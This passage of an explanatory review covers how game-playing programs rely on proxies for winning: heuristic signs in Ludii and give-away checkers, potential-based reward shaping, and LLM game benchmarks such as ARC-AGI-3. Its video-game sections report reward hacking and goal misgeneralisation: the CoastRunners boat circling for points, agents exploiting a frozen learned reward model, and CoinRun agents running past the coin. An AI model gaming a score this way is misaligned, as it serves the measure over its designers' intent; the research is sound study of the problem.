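The largest such test used Ludii, a general game system from Maastricht University that focuses on traditional board games. *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2021) covered the 695 games in Ludii's library that had at least two players, alternating turns and no hidden information. It compared 27 programs, each of which evaluated positions with a single heuristic. Thirteen features supplied two heuristics each, one that rewarded more of the feature and one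 that rewarded less. The remaining program scored every position as zero. All the programs searched two moves ahead and played against one another.

The table gives the results for six of the features. A heuristic was the sole best in a game if it had a higher win rate there than every other heuristic.

| Feature | Average wins, rewarding more | Average wins, rewarding less | Games where "more" was sole best | Games where "less" was sole best |
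|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 62.09% | 39.88% | 181 | 12 |
| Mobility | 57.75% | 43.58% | 65 | 13 |
| Closeness to corners | 57.27% | 40.92% | 44 | 9 |
| Closeness to sides | 56.36% | 43.86% | 31 | 14 |
| Progress towards a line | 54.86% | 44.28% | 73 | 3 |
| Closeness to the centre | 54.53% | 44.59% | 37 | 13 |

Having more pieces was the best heuristic on average. But in 514 of the 695 games some other heuristic did at least as well, and in 12 having fewer pieces was the best single heuristic.

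Some signs are more stable than others. When a material heuristic was the sole best, it rewarded fewer pieces in 6% of cases. The corresponding share was 17% for mobility and 31% for closeness to the sides of the board. Across all 13 features, a heuristic that rewarded less came out on top in 91 of the 652 games that had a sole best, or about one in seven. A player that always assumes more is better would have ruled out the best heuristic in those games. (Negative mobility rewards having few moves oneself, so it differs from the inverse mobility that misled Cluneplayer.)

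The features also overlap. Closeness to corners, for example, counts a player's pieces, with more weight for those near a corner, so the positive version also rewards owning more pieces. This may account for much of its 57%. When a feature did not apply to a game, Stephenson and colleagues substituted the result of the program that scored everything as zero, which won 48.52% on average. The 49.83% average for the player's score in the game is therefore a poor measure of how that feature performed in games that keep score.

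### Choosing a heuristic from the rules

A program that always maximises material wins 62.09% of the time. Stephenson and colleagues asked whether a program could do better by reading the rules first. Ludii describes games with keywords called ludemes, which stand for concepts such as a square board, a piece or a line. The researchers listed which of the 547 ludemes each game used and trained models to predict each heuristic's win rate from this list. They tested the models on each game in turn, after training them on the other 694.

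The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree predicts a heuristic's win rate by checking which ludemes the game contains. The program then picks the heuristic with the highest predicted win rate. The regret of this choice is the gap between that heuristic's actual win rate and that of the best heuristic for the game.

| Method of choosing | Average win rate | Average regret (percentage points) |
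|---|---|---|
| Always more material | 62.09% | 16.62 |
| One decision tree | 67.95% | 10.76 |
| Results from the most similar games | 70.46% | 8.25 |
| Random forest | 71.03% | 7.68 |
| Best heuristic, known only afterwards | 78.71% | 0 |

The random forest captured 54% of the possible improvement over material without playing any practice games, which suggests that the rules contain a good deal of information about which proxy to use.

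Some of the remaining regret is probably due to chance. When a heuristic plays ten games against each of ten opponents, its win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The heuristic that looks best afterwards will often have been lucky, which is the optimizer's curse again. If ten heuristics were equally good in a game, the luckiest would on average appear 7.7 points better than it was, and choosing any of the ten would produce an average regret of the same amount. Real heuristics differ in quality, so the effect is smaller, but even perfect prediction would leave some measured regret.

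### Shallow search, weak opponents and related games

Every program searched two moves ahead, so these results can show transfer failures but not Goodhart failures. A material count that wins 62% of its games at depth two may do better or worse at depth ten.

The opponents were also weak. Nearly half of them used a heuristic with a negative sign, and all of those heuristics won less than half their games on average. A heuristic can do well against weak opponents but be of little use against a competent player, as happened with goal proximity for Świechowski and Mańdziuk's player in Pentago.

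The prediction test may also be too easy, because removing one game from the training data can leave close relatives of it behind. The library includes 88 games of the mancala family, in which players sow seeds around a ring of holes, and 85 race games with dice and a track. The method that copied results from the most similar games did almost as well as the random forest, as one would expect if much of the information came from relatives. A stricter test would remove all 88 mancala games at once and then predict which heuristics work in them.

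A list of ludemes also omits numbers and the way the parts of a rule fit together. In Yavalath, a player wins by making a line of four but loses by making a line of three. Swapping the two numbers would leave the list unchanged, so the model would make the same predictions for a very different game.

Finally, the averages depend on which games are in the library. In most traditional games, capturing pieces is an advantage. The material heuristic would have had a much lower win rate in a library with as many reversed games as ordinary ones.

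### Checkers and give-away checkers

Comparing two games with the same moves and opposite goals is a clearer test of a heuristic's sign. In give-away checkers, the pieces move as in checkers, but a player wins by losing all of them or by having no legal move. *Evolutionary-based heuristic generators for checkers and give-away checkers* (Mańdziuk, Kusiak and Walȩdzik, 2007) used one procedure to produce evaluations for both games.

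Their more successful method starts with 350 random sets of weights, so a feature's weight can begin with either sign. It then repeatedly combines the better sets and drops the worse ones. The method first considers positions near the end of a game, where a search can often reach the actual result, and keeps the weights that best predict that result. It then works back to the opening six turns at a time, using the best evaluation so far to judge the positions that the search reaches. The features include counts of ordinary pieces and kings, pieces that can move, and distance to the far side of the board.

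Mańdziuk and colleagues found that the obvious strategy for give-away checkers, reversing the sign of material and losing pieces as quickly as possible, works badly. A player with one piece left has few moves and may be unable to force the opponent to capture it. They show two positions in which White has a single piece, Black has several, and White loses anyway. Having fewer pieces helps at the end of the game, but before that a player needs enough of them to control which captures the opponent has to make.

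The evolved weights were consistent with this. Most features received roughly opposite weights for the player's own count and the opponent's count, but pieces and kings did not. The researchers attributed this exception to a conflict between the goal of losing pieces and the need to stay mobile. Breakthrough Suicide created a similar conflict for Fluxplayer, which kept its pawns away from the losing row but ran out of other moves.

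In give-away checkers, the best evaluation scored 75% over 40 games against TD-GAC, a program that had learned the game by playing it. That evaluation used separate weights for the opening, the phase with kings and the endgame. It had somewhat of an advantage because it searched six moves ahead and TD-GAC only four, although TD-GAC's features partly covered one more move.

A second experiment is relevant to Goodhart's law. Mańdziuk and colleagues had usually evolved their evaluations with searches of about four moves. They then tested the evaluations in searches of ten moves against a program that searched equally deeply but scored every unfinished position as a draw. Nine of the 15 evaluations scored at least 75% in 20 games, and none scored below 50%. When the evaluations searched only six moves ahead and their opponent still searched ten, 12 of the 15 scored at least 55%. The evaluations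 evidently remained useful in much deeper searches than they were evolved with. The researchers did not vary the depth step by step against a fixed opponent, so the evaluations may still have lost some of their advantage as the search deepened.

The ranking of the evaluations depended heavily on the opponent. One evaluation had the second-best score of the 15 against TD-GAC (69%) but the worst against the program without an evaluation (50%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large change in rank, even with only twenty games.

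Mańdziuk and colleagues show that one set of features can serve both checkers and give-away checkers if the program relearns the weights. They report no matches in which a program played give-away checkers with an evaluation evolved for checkers, so their work does not show how much worse a program would play with the checkers weights.

### Why reversing a value is not enough

Kuhlmann and Stone, of the Texas team, tried carrying learned values directly into a game with the opposite goal. Their *Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games* (2007) describes a program that recognises variants of games it has played before. It turns the rules into a graph that omits names and the order of statements, then compares this with graphs of known games and their likely variants. These variants may have a larger board, a different number of pieces or swapped payoffs for winning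 and losing. With about 100 games in memory, the program needed at most 27 seconds, which would fit within a typical start clock.

The program had learned a value between 0 and 100 for each tic-tac-toe position it had encountered. For inverted tic-tac-toe, where completing a line loses, it started each of these positions at 100 minus its old value and kept learning. When it had first trained on 10,000 matches of the ordinary game, it did significantly better for about 700 matches than a program that learned the inverted game from scratch.

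Subtracting from 100 is correct for finished games but not for positions where a player still has a choice. Suppose a player is about to make the last move and has several options with payoffs v₁ to vₙ in the ordinary game. The true values are

ordinary game: V = max(v₁, …, vₙ)

inverted game: max(100 − v₁, …, 100 − vₙ) = 100 − min(v₁, …, vₙ).

The program's starting value is 100 − max(v₁, …, vₙ), which matches the true value only if all the options have the same payoff. If one move wins the ordinary game and another loses it, the position is worth 100 in both versions, because the player can choose the losing move when the goal is reversed. The program would initially value the position at 0 in the reversed game.

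For the same reason, position values for give-away checkers can't be found just by reversing the sign of those for checkers. Reversing the goal changes what both players try to do, so a position that is good in checkers can be good, bad or balanced in give-away checkers. In inverted tic-tac-toe, the starting values were still better than none, and further learning could correct them.

In a small version of checkers, the program copied its values unchanged from a game with five pieces a side to one with four, which helped throughout the matches shown. In a small chess game, it learned on a three-by-three board, then used averages of the values for smaller boards as its starting values on a four-by-four board. It did better than a program learning from scratch for the first 1,200 matches but worse between about 2,500 and 4,000. Kuhlmann and Stone suspected that it had fitted its values too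 closely to the smaller board. The disadvantage was larger for a program with 1,000 matches of earlier experience than for one with 100.

### Features that refer to the payoff

One way to avoid the problem of signs is to use features that already take the goal into account. *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer* (Banerjee and Stone, 2007) described positions by the shape of the game tree just ahead. After each possible move, the program checked the opponent's replies and its own next moves, and marked which ended the game in a win, loss or draw. It ignored the board and the number of equivalent moves. For example, a fork, where the player can win next turn whatever the opponent does, has the same meaning in tic-tac-toe and Othello.

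The program found 12 such shapes in tic-tac-toe and calculated the average value it had learned for each. It then used these averages as starting values in small versions of Connect Four, Othello and Go, and learned the rest from up to 3,000 matches. If the goal changes, the program marks different positions as wins, so the shapes keep their relation to the payoff. The method transfers no knowledge of pieces, lines or territory.

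The value of a shape still depended on the opponent. One of the 12 averaged 40 points against an opponent that took immediate wins and avoided immediate losses, 49 against a random player, and 58 against one that deliberately played badly near the end. The program gives unknown positions a starting value of 50, so the same shape counted against a position in the first case and in its favor in the last.

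Against the strongest of the three opponents, the program learned faster in all three games than one without earlier experience. But a program that searched the same distance ahead and assumed good replies did even better. The values learned from tic-tac-toe were too low, at 57 to 63 points for forks worth 100. In Othello against the two weaker opponents, the learned values did better than the search, because these opponents often missed the replies that the search assumed. The learned values are therefore useful if a player meets the same weak opponent again, but call for caution if the next opponent is stronger.

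Michulke and Thielscher, in *Neural Networks for State Evaluation in General Game Playing*, took the goal from the rules instead, as Fluxplayer does. Their program converts each winning condition into a neural network. Each fact in the condition becomes an input, which is 1 if the fact holds and −1 if it does not, and each "and" or "or" becomes an artificial neuron that combines its inputs. For a winning condition that requires three facts, the network outputs about −0.99 if none holds, −0.90 if one does, −0.42 if two do and 0.50 if all three do. Because the output rises with each fact that holds, the network can evaluate positions before any training.

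Training then adjusts its weights to the results of matches. The program uses the final position and the positions leading up to it, which count less unless search has proved that they were already won or lost, in which case they count fully. The table shows the average payoff against Fluxplayer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each figure without training comes from 300 matches, and each figure with training is the average over five runs of 500 matches.

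| Game | Search | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentago | One move ahead | 42.67 | 74.28 |
| Pentago | 5 seconds per move | 51.64 | 54.54 |
| Three-dimensional tic-tac-toe | One move ahead | 50 | 50 |
| Three-dimensional tic-tac-toe | 5 seconds per move | 61.33 | 54.5 |

Training greatly improved the evaluation for Pentago, but most of the benefit disappeared with deeper search. Deeper search may have found many of the same good moves without training, or it may have reached positions where the trained network was wrong. In three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, training made play worse. Michulke and Thielscher thought the network had adapted too closely to the matches it was trained on. The one-move test cannot confirm this, because the first player always won and the two programs took turns going first.

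The program carries only its method from one game to the next. It builds a new network when the goal changes, so it would start inverted tic-tac-toe with the correct goal. But the conversion takes a lot of computation when a rule has many variables. The rule for a winning row in Pentago has 21, and trying every combination would produce more than 10 billion versions. The program reduced these to 12 by using the order of the squares, though not all rules allow such a shortcut.

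### What a trained network can reuse

Other researchers let programs learn their own features. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games*, defined patterns that describe the area around a move, such as whether it completes a line of five or traps an enemy pawn between two pieces. The patterns work on almost any board, and the program learns for each game whether they make a move more or less attractive. These weights have to be learned again for each game because completing a line can be the best possible move in one game and the worst in its inverted version. In tests on 33 games, a faster method of checking the patterns significantly improved play. The researchers thought such patterns might help with transfer between games, but this experiment tested efficiency rather than transfer.

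Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, measured transfer directly. They trained neural networks by self-play, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Given a position, each network returns an estimate of the result and a probability for each move, which together guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The network applies the same small filters across the whole board, so it can run on boards of other sizes. Training took 20 hours for each game on eight graphics processors.

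To move a network to another game, the researchers matched the parts of its input that recorded the same thing, such as where each player's pieces are, and copied the corresponding weights. They deliberately ignored differences in the rules. The network itself receives no description of the goal, so its input does not show whether the goal has been reversed.

Their clearest example is Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In misère Hex, the player who makes a connection loses. The table gives the win rates of networks trained on ordinary Hex against a network trained for 20 hours on the game being played. All matches used an 11×11 board.

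| Board used for the original training | Ordinary Hex, no retraining | Misère Hex, no retraining | Misère Hex, 20 hours of retraining | The same, with the final layers reset first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 15% | 0% | 57% | 87% |
| 9×9 | 56% | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| 11×11 | – | 0% | 98% | 93% |
| 13×13 | 0% | 0% | 57% | 73% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

A network trained on the 9×9 board won 56% of its games of ordinary Hex on the larger board, but it lost all 300 when the goal was reversed. This is strong evidence of a transfer failure, since the board and the moves were the same. It does not prove that the network did worse than having no knowledge at all, because Soemers and colleagues did not include an untrained network in this comparison, and one might also have lost every game.

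After retraining, the networks from the 9×9 and 11×11 boards easily beat a network that had trained only on misère Hex. They had probably already learned to recognise connections, which matter in both versions, and needed to learn only how to treat them. For a simple heuristic, this would mean keeping the feature and changing its sign. However, the retrained networks had 40 hours of training in total and their opponent had 20, so the result does not show that starting with ordinary Hex is better than spending all 40 hours on misère Hex.

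The network trained on the 19×19 board failed even after retraining. It was already a weak player, because games on a large board take longer and the network completes less training in the same time. Resetting the final layers, which turn the network's internal features into a value and a choice of move, did not help. This suggests that the problem lay in earlier layers and was not just a reversed sign in the output.

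Changing what counts as a connection could hurt a network's play for longer than reversing the goal. In Diagonal Hex, only diagonal links count. A network trained on 11×11 Diagonal Hex won just 6% of its games of ordinary Hex after 20 hours of retraining. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the new links may be too different, or that the network had learned to expect draws, which are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. But in a second experiment, which adjusted the size of the networks, the win rate was 42%. The networks for these two games already had the same number of parameters, so the adjustment should have changed little. Single training runs evidently vary a lot, and only the larger and repeated effects are reliable.

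The most successful transfer without retraining between different games, rather than between board sizes of one game, was from Minishogi, a small form of Japanese chess, to full shogi. The Minishogi network won 97% of its games against one trained on shogi. When the shogi network played Minishogi, it won none. The program completed far more training in 20 hours on the smaller game, so the 97% reflects a weak opponent as well as useful knowledge from a game with the same goal and mostly the same pieces.

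McEwan and Thielscher, who applied deep transfer learning to new variants of games, concluded that earlier attempts in general game playing had limited success. The networks in the Ludii experiments had 20 hours to adapt to each new game, but a player in the Stanford competition had at most 40 minutes, so the figures without retraining are the relevant ones for such a player.

### Predicting which search will work

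Later work on Ludii returned to the idea of choosing a method from a game's rules, with more detailed descriptions of the games. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) defines 428 properties, from the shape of the board to the average length of a game. Some come directly from the rules and others from simulated play. In 10,000 random games of Havannah, for example, 73% of wins came from closing a loop and 27% from connecting parts of the board. Piette and colleagues point out that such figures depend on who is playing. Loops may be common among random players because nobody tries to prevent them, so a model that relies on this figure could misjudge games between competent players.

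Research also shifted from heuristics to variants of Monte Carlo tree search, which differ in how they explore moves and play out simulated games. Researchers collected 268,386 plays between 61 agents using these variants in 1,494 games. That is about 180 plays per game, or one for every ten possible pairings of agents, so a model has to combine information from many games to predict a particular match.

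In autumn 2024, the machine-learning contest website Kaggle hosted a public competition on this problem. *UM-Game-Playing-Strength-of-MCTS*, by the entrant rvats20 (2024), describes the competition as an evaluation of how strongly these algorithms play. Contestants received the properties of a game and of two search variants, and had to predict how well the first would do against the second. The winning team's software could also generate new rule sets, which provided more games for training. Entries were scored on the accuracy of their predictions, so a good entry did not have to play any game well.

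In the UCLouvain master's thesis *Game-Specific vs. Generalized MCTS Approaches*, Savary–Kerneïs (2026) tested how useful such predictions are for choosing an agent, using hundreds of two-player games without chance or hidden information. The models in the thesis predicted broad trends, such as which kinds of search suit which kinds of game, but could not reliably identify the best variant for a particular game. Adding more games to the training data eventually stopped helping. Savary–Kerneïs concluded that the game descriptions leave out important aspects of how play develops.

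The predictions were more useful as a starting point. The program gave each variant a provisional score based on the game's properties, then updated it with the results of test matches. This worked best when the prediction had little weight. Suppose a model predicts that a variant will win 62% of its games, but the variant wins only 20 of its first 50. The estimate falls to 44% if the prediction counts as much as ten matches, but only to 61% if it counts as much as 1,000, in which case the program will keep choosing a variant that is losing.

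## 2013 to 2026: score and progress in video games

The rules of most board games assign a payoff only at the end, so a general game player has to construct its own measure of progress. Most video games supply one, a running score. Where a game has no score, researchers often add a measure for training, such as a small reward for each step towards the goal. A program can read these measures at every move without analysing the rules. But they are proxies for winning, and an agent that maximises them can lose.

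### A competition in unseen arcade games

In 2013, Tom Schaul released the first engine for the Video Game Description Language, in which a short text defines a small arcade game. The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) began a year later. The organisers designed new games for every event, and entrants submitted their agents without knowing which games they would play (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, *General Video Game AI*, 2018).

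Unlike the Stanford competition, GVGAI did not give players the rules. In the planning tracks, an agent had a forward model, a simulator that could copy the current game state and compute the result of an action. The agent could also read the score, the positions of objects and whether anyone had won, but it had to discover what each object did. In two-player games, the organisers did not disclose whether the players were rivals or partners, so an agent could not assume that harming the other player would help.

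Agents had 40 milliseconds for each move, which was rarely enough to simulate a whole game, so they needed a way to judge unfinished positions. The score was an obvious choice. One sample agent included with the software looked one step ahead and tried to raise its score while staying close to other characters and portals.

The organisers ranked the agents in each game by their share of wins, then by score, then by game length. The top ten received from 25 points down to 1. Winning was therefore the true objective, but score decided the order in hard games that no agent could win.

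More search did little to close the gap between score and winning. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment by Mark Nelson, who gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times the usual budget. Its results improved only slightly, mainly because it lost less often rather than won more. Changing the objective had a larger effect in another experiment, where a tree search's win rate rose from 32.24% to 42.38% when it maximised exploration of the level as well as score. Score alone evidently did too little to guide that search to the parts of a level where it could win.

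### Points that lead away from the win

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) designed games to exploit this weakness and ran 36 GVGAI agents ten times on each of 11 levels. The clearest test of score against winning is SisterSaviour, in which an agent can rescue three hostages for one point each or kill them for two each. Only an agent that has rescued all three can defeat the enemies, which earns another 14 points. An agent that kills the hostages scores more at first but then loses the game.

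The agents carried out the winning plan in 14 of 360 runs, and no agent did so more than six times out of ten. The failure count does not separate agents that killed hostages from those that failed in other ways, so it overstates how often the points caused the failure. The short time limit probably also contributed, because an agent that could simulate the whole game would have foreseen the loss.

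Most of the other levels test the opposite choice. In one version of WaferThinMints, an agent can win at any time by leaving through an exit, or first collect nine items for a point each. The agents collected all nine in 235 of 360 runs without an exit, but in only 48 with one. Anderson and colleagues count the early exits as failures, but that is right only if score is the true objective. The competition ranks a safe win with few points above a high score without a win, so leaving early is a reasonable policy.

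Learning agents have similar problems. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four of these games. In Flower, a seed is worth nothing when it sprouts but ten points once it has grown into a flower. The agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then dropped as it became better at collecting them, because it no longer gave them time to grow. It averaged 229 points, while a planner using A* search averaged 605. The agent was trained to maximise the right quantity, but immediate points were a poor guide to the total.

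In WaferThinMints, eating a tenth mint kills the agent and deducts 20 points. A losing run ends at about −11, because the agent has already eaten nine mints, and every other run ends at zero or above. A2C averaged −6.21, so it must have lost more than half its games. Bontrager and colleagues note that this agent had not finished learning after five million frames, so longer training might have helped.

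### A bonus that an agent cannot farm

Researchers who add their own rewards can avoid one of these traps. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best way to play. They describe an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

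Their solution gives each position s a potential Φ(s), which can be any estimate of how promising the position is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Over a line of play s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because all the terms in between cancel. If the potential is zero wherever the game ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every line of play from the same start gets the same total bonus, so the optimal policy does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any bonus that does not have this form, there is some game in which it makes a different policy optimal.

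Suppose γ = 1, the goal is ten steps away, reaching it earns 20 points, and the game stops after 100 moves. One designer gives +1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away. Another uses a potential equal to the negative of the distance to the goal, which adds +1 for a step toward it and −1 for a step away.

| Behaviour | Reward for the goal | Bonus for steps nearer only | Total | Potential-based bonus | Total |
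|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Step forward and back for 100 moves | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Step forward and back for 90 moves, then walk to the goal | 20 | 55 | 75 | 10 | 30 |

With the first bonus, each loop of one step forward and one step back earns +1, so an agent earns more by pacing than by walking straight to the goal. It earns the most by delaying the win until the last possible moment, and without the move limit it would have no reason to win. With the potential-based bonus, the same loop earns nothing.

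An agent that is one step from the goal when it reaches the move limit has collected 9 points of potential-based bonus. The guarantee fails here because it requires the potential to be zero at the end of the game. Setting the potential to zero at the move limit as well restores the guarantee, because every line of play then receives the same total bonus of 10 points.

### What the guarantee does not cover

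The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which a limited search may never find. A program that looks five moves ahead receives a total bonus of Φ(s₅) − Φ(s₀) along each line. Φ(s₀) is the same for every line, so the program chooses the one with the highest Φ(s₅) unless it finds a real reward. Φ then acts as an ordinary evaluation function and can mislead the search in the same ways. For example, if Φ measures closeness to the goal and the way round a wall begins with six steps in the wrong direction, the program will stay at the wall.

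A half-trained agent has the same problem. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a common family of learning algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to starting the agent with Φ as its estimate of each position's value. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but a bad one starts the agent with wrong values that it has to unlearn, like the inverted tic-tac-toe values that Kuhlmann and Stone's program started with. The agent will eventually correct them if it keeps trying every move, but training often stops long before then.

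### The boat that did not finish

OpenAI reported the best-known example of a misleading score in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, people normally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise this score.

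The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

This is a Goodhart failure. For a boat racing normally, hitting more targets usually means having covered more of the course, so the score partly indicates progress. The agent broke this link by finding a loop that earned points every time, as the one-sided bonus does in the table. A potential-based bonus for distance along the course would have given nothing for the loop, but the agent could still have collected the points for the targets. Clark and Amodei described a single game and did not compare agents at different stages of training, so their example shows that the failure can happen but not how much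 optimisation it takes.

Rewards learned from people can fail in the same way. In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict which behaviour people preferred, then trained agents to maximise the reward it predicted. When they froze the network and trained a new agent on it, the agent in some games earned a high predicted reward but scored poorly. Collecting human judgements throughout training largely prevented this, because people could mark down each exploit as it appeared.

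### The coin at the end of the level

In CoastRunners, the reward differed from what the designers wanted. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs to the right past obstacles and monsters. The only reward is for reaching a coin.

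During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

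This is a transfer failure by the definitions used for board games. Going to the end of the level was a perfect proxy for reaching the coin in training, but it stopped being one when the coin moved. The proxy failed without the agents optimising any harder. The agents may have learned to head right or to look for the wall at the end of the level. It is hard to tell which, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels.

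A small change to the training levels can help if the designer knows which features to separate. Placing the coin at random in about 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Stuart Armstrong and colleagues reported an agent that went for the moved coin without new rewards. Their method looks for different goals that fit the training levels equally well, using unlabelled examples in which achieving one goal doesn't mean achieving another.

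Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a more general approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their training procedure favours levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible result. An agent that heads for the end of the level has high regret on the rare levels where the coin is somewhere else, so it sees more of them. In their experiments, this reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The method also requires the level generator to produce at least a few levels that distinguish the two goals.

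### A puzzle heuristic that leads to a dead end

Stephen Lavelle published PuzzleScript, a language for grid puzzles, in 2013. Each game's file states the winning condition, for example that every player must be on a door. *PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) made thousands of these games available to AI programs. It turns each winning condition into a distance, a form of the goal proximity that Fluxplayer calculated from a game's rules. Search programs use this distance as a heuristic, and learning agents receive the change in distance at each step as their reward.

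Apart from discounting, this reward has the potential-based form. Over an episode it adds up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so an agent gets the most reward by winning. It still fails in Atlas Shrank, where the player has to carry boulders to build a staircase to a door. The learning agents walk along the ground floor until they are directly below the door, then stay there. Every way out first increases the distance, and random exploration almost never leads to a staircase. The agents therefore never find the winning policy, although the theorem guarantees that it remains optimal.

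Earle and colleagues call such heuristics "sparse (or even misleading)" for search as well. In Sokoban, for example, pushing a crate into a corner beside its target reduces the distance between them but makes the level impossible, because the player can't pull the crate out. Breadth-first search, which ignores this distance, completely solved half of the small set of test games. Monte Carlo tree search did poorly because random playouts almost never produce the exact sequence of moves a puzzle requires.

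Earle and colleagues also trained a neural network to correct the heuristic. The network learned to predict the smallest distance that an A* search had found anywhere beyond a position, and then guided the next search. The results were promising, but the researchers do not claim that this method clearly beats a single A* search with the original heuristic, and it did worse in Atlas Shrank.

PuzzleJAX scores agents by the share of levels they win, so an agent can hardly get a high score without real success. The language models in the first tests won few levels even though they were given the rules. Earle and colleagues write that the tests need to be repeated with newer models.

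### When the benchmark's score is the proxy

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark for language models, adapts 118 GVGAI games. The model reads a text description of the rules and the current position, then replies with a move. Its overall score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1: the win rate, the normalised game score, the share of moves that have a visible effect, and a measure that rewards short games. A model can therefore score up to 0.75 without winning.

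GPT-4o-mini scored 0.450 on Brainman, where it won no games, but only 0.349 on Surround, where it won every game, partly because only 22% of its Surround moves had a visible effect. Li and colleagues defend the equal weights by showing that the four numbers are not redundant. The average therefore describes behaviour more fully, but this does not make it a better measure of success.

Li and colleagues also report win rates for nine language models in six games, with 25 runs per game. The newest model, Gemini 3 Flash, won 96% of its runs in Escape, 80% in Aliens, 76% in Zelda and 68% in Sokoban, but only 4% on harder Sokoban levels designed by people. No model won at Boulderdash, in which the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders. OLETS, the planning agent that won the first GVGAI competition, won 56% of its Boulderdash runs. OLETS could simulate the results of its moves with a forward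 model, which the language models lacked, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of simulation than of understanding of the game.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) score game points directly in *AI GAMESTORE*. They used a language model to write simplified versions of 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam, which people tested and corrected. Human players had two minutes per game. The AI models had the same game time, but the game paused every second while they decided what to do. For each game, the researchers set the median human score to 100 and limited the models' scores to between 1 and 10,000, then took the geometric mean across games.

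The best of seven models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, reached 8.5% of the human level. The models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 of the 100 games and did moderately well in most of the others, so this figure does not describe how well the best model played a typical game. A model that scores 30 in 65 games and the minimum of 1 in the other 35 has a geometric mean of about 9. Lowering the minimum to 0.1 would reduce this to about 4, even if the model played exactly the same way.

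A score from two minutes of play is also an imperfect measure of mastery. The models beat the median player in a few easy games where quickly carrying out a simple strategy was enough. A player who spends the two minutes learning how a game works could score less than one who repeats the first thing that earns points, even if the player who was learning would do far better in an hour.

The newest models tested in GVGAI-LLM and AI GameStore are several generations older than those of autumn 2026, so their low scores are not evidence about what current models can do.

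### Games without a stated goal

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, does not supply a measure of progress. It has 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels, that the foundation's designers made from scratch. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions or description of the goal. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* adds that models do not know how the benchmark scores them and cannot see their score as they play. They see only the grid and which level they have reached.

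The benchmark measures how few actions a player needs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), ten people tried each game, and for each level the researchers took roughly the median number of actions, h, among those who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15, and an agent's score for the game cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels it completes. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person to complete each level scores 25%, and one that matches a person on the first level but completes no others scores 6.7%.

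A complete but slow solution can thus receive a low score, and a high score on a level does not prove understanding. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level happened to be forgiving enough for this to succeed. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Like the CoinRun agents, it relied on a rule that had worked in the first levels it played.

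The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human actions. Official scores therefore come from private games. Handwritten strategies transferred poorly too. One set of instructions and tools raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and left it at 0% in another.

At launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The scores then rose quickly:

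| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
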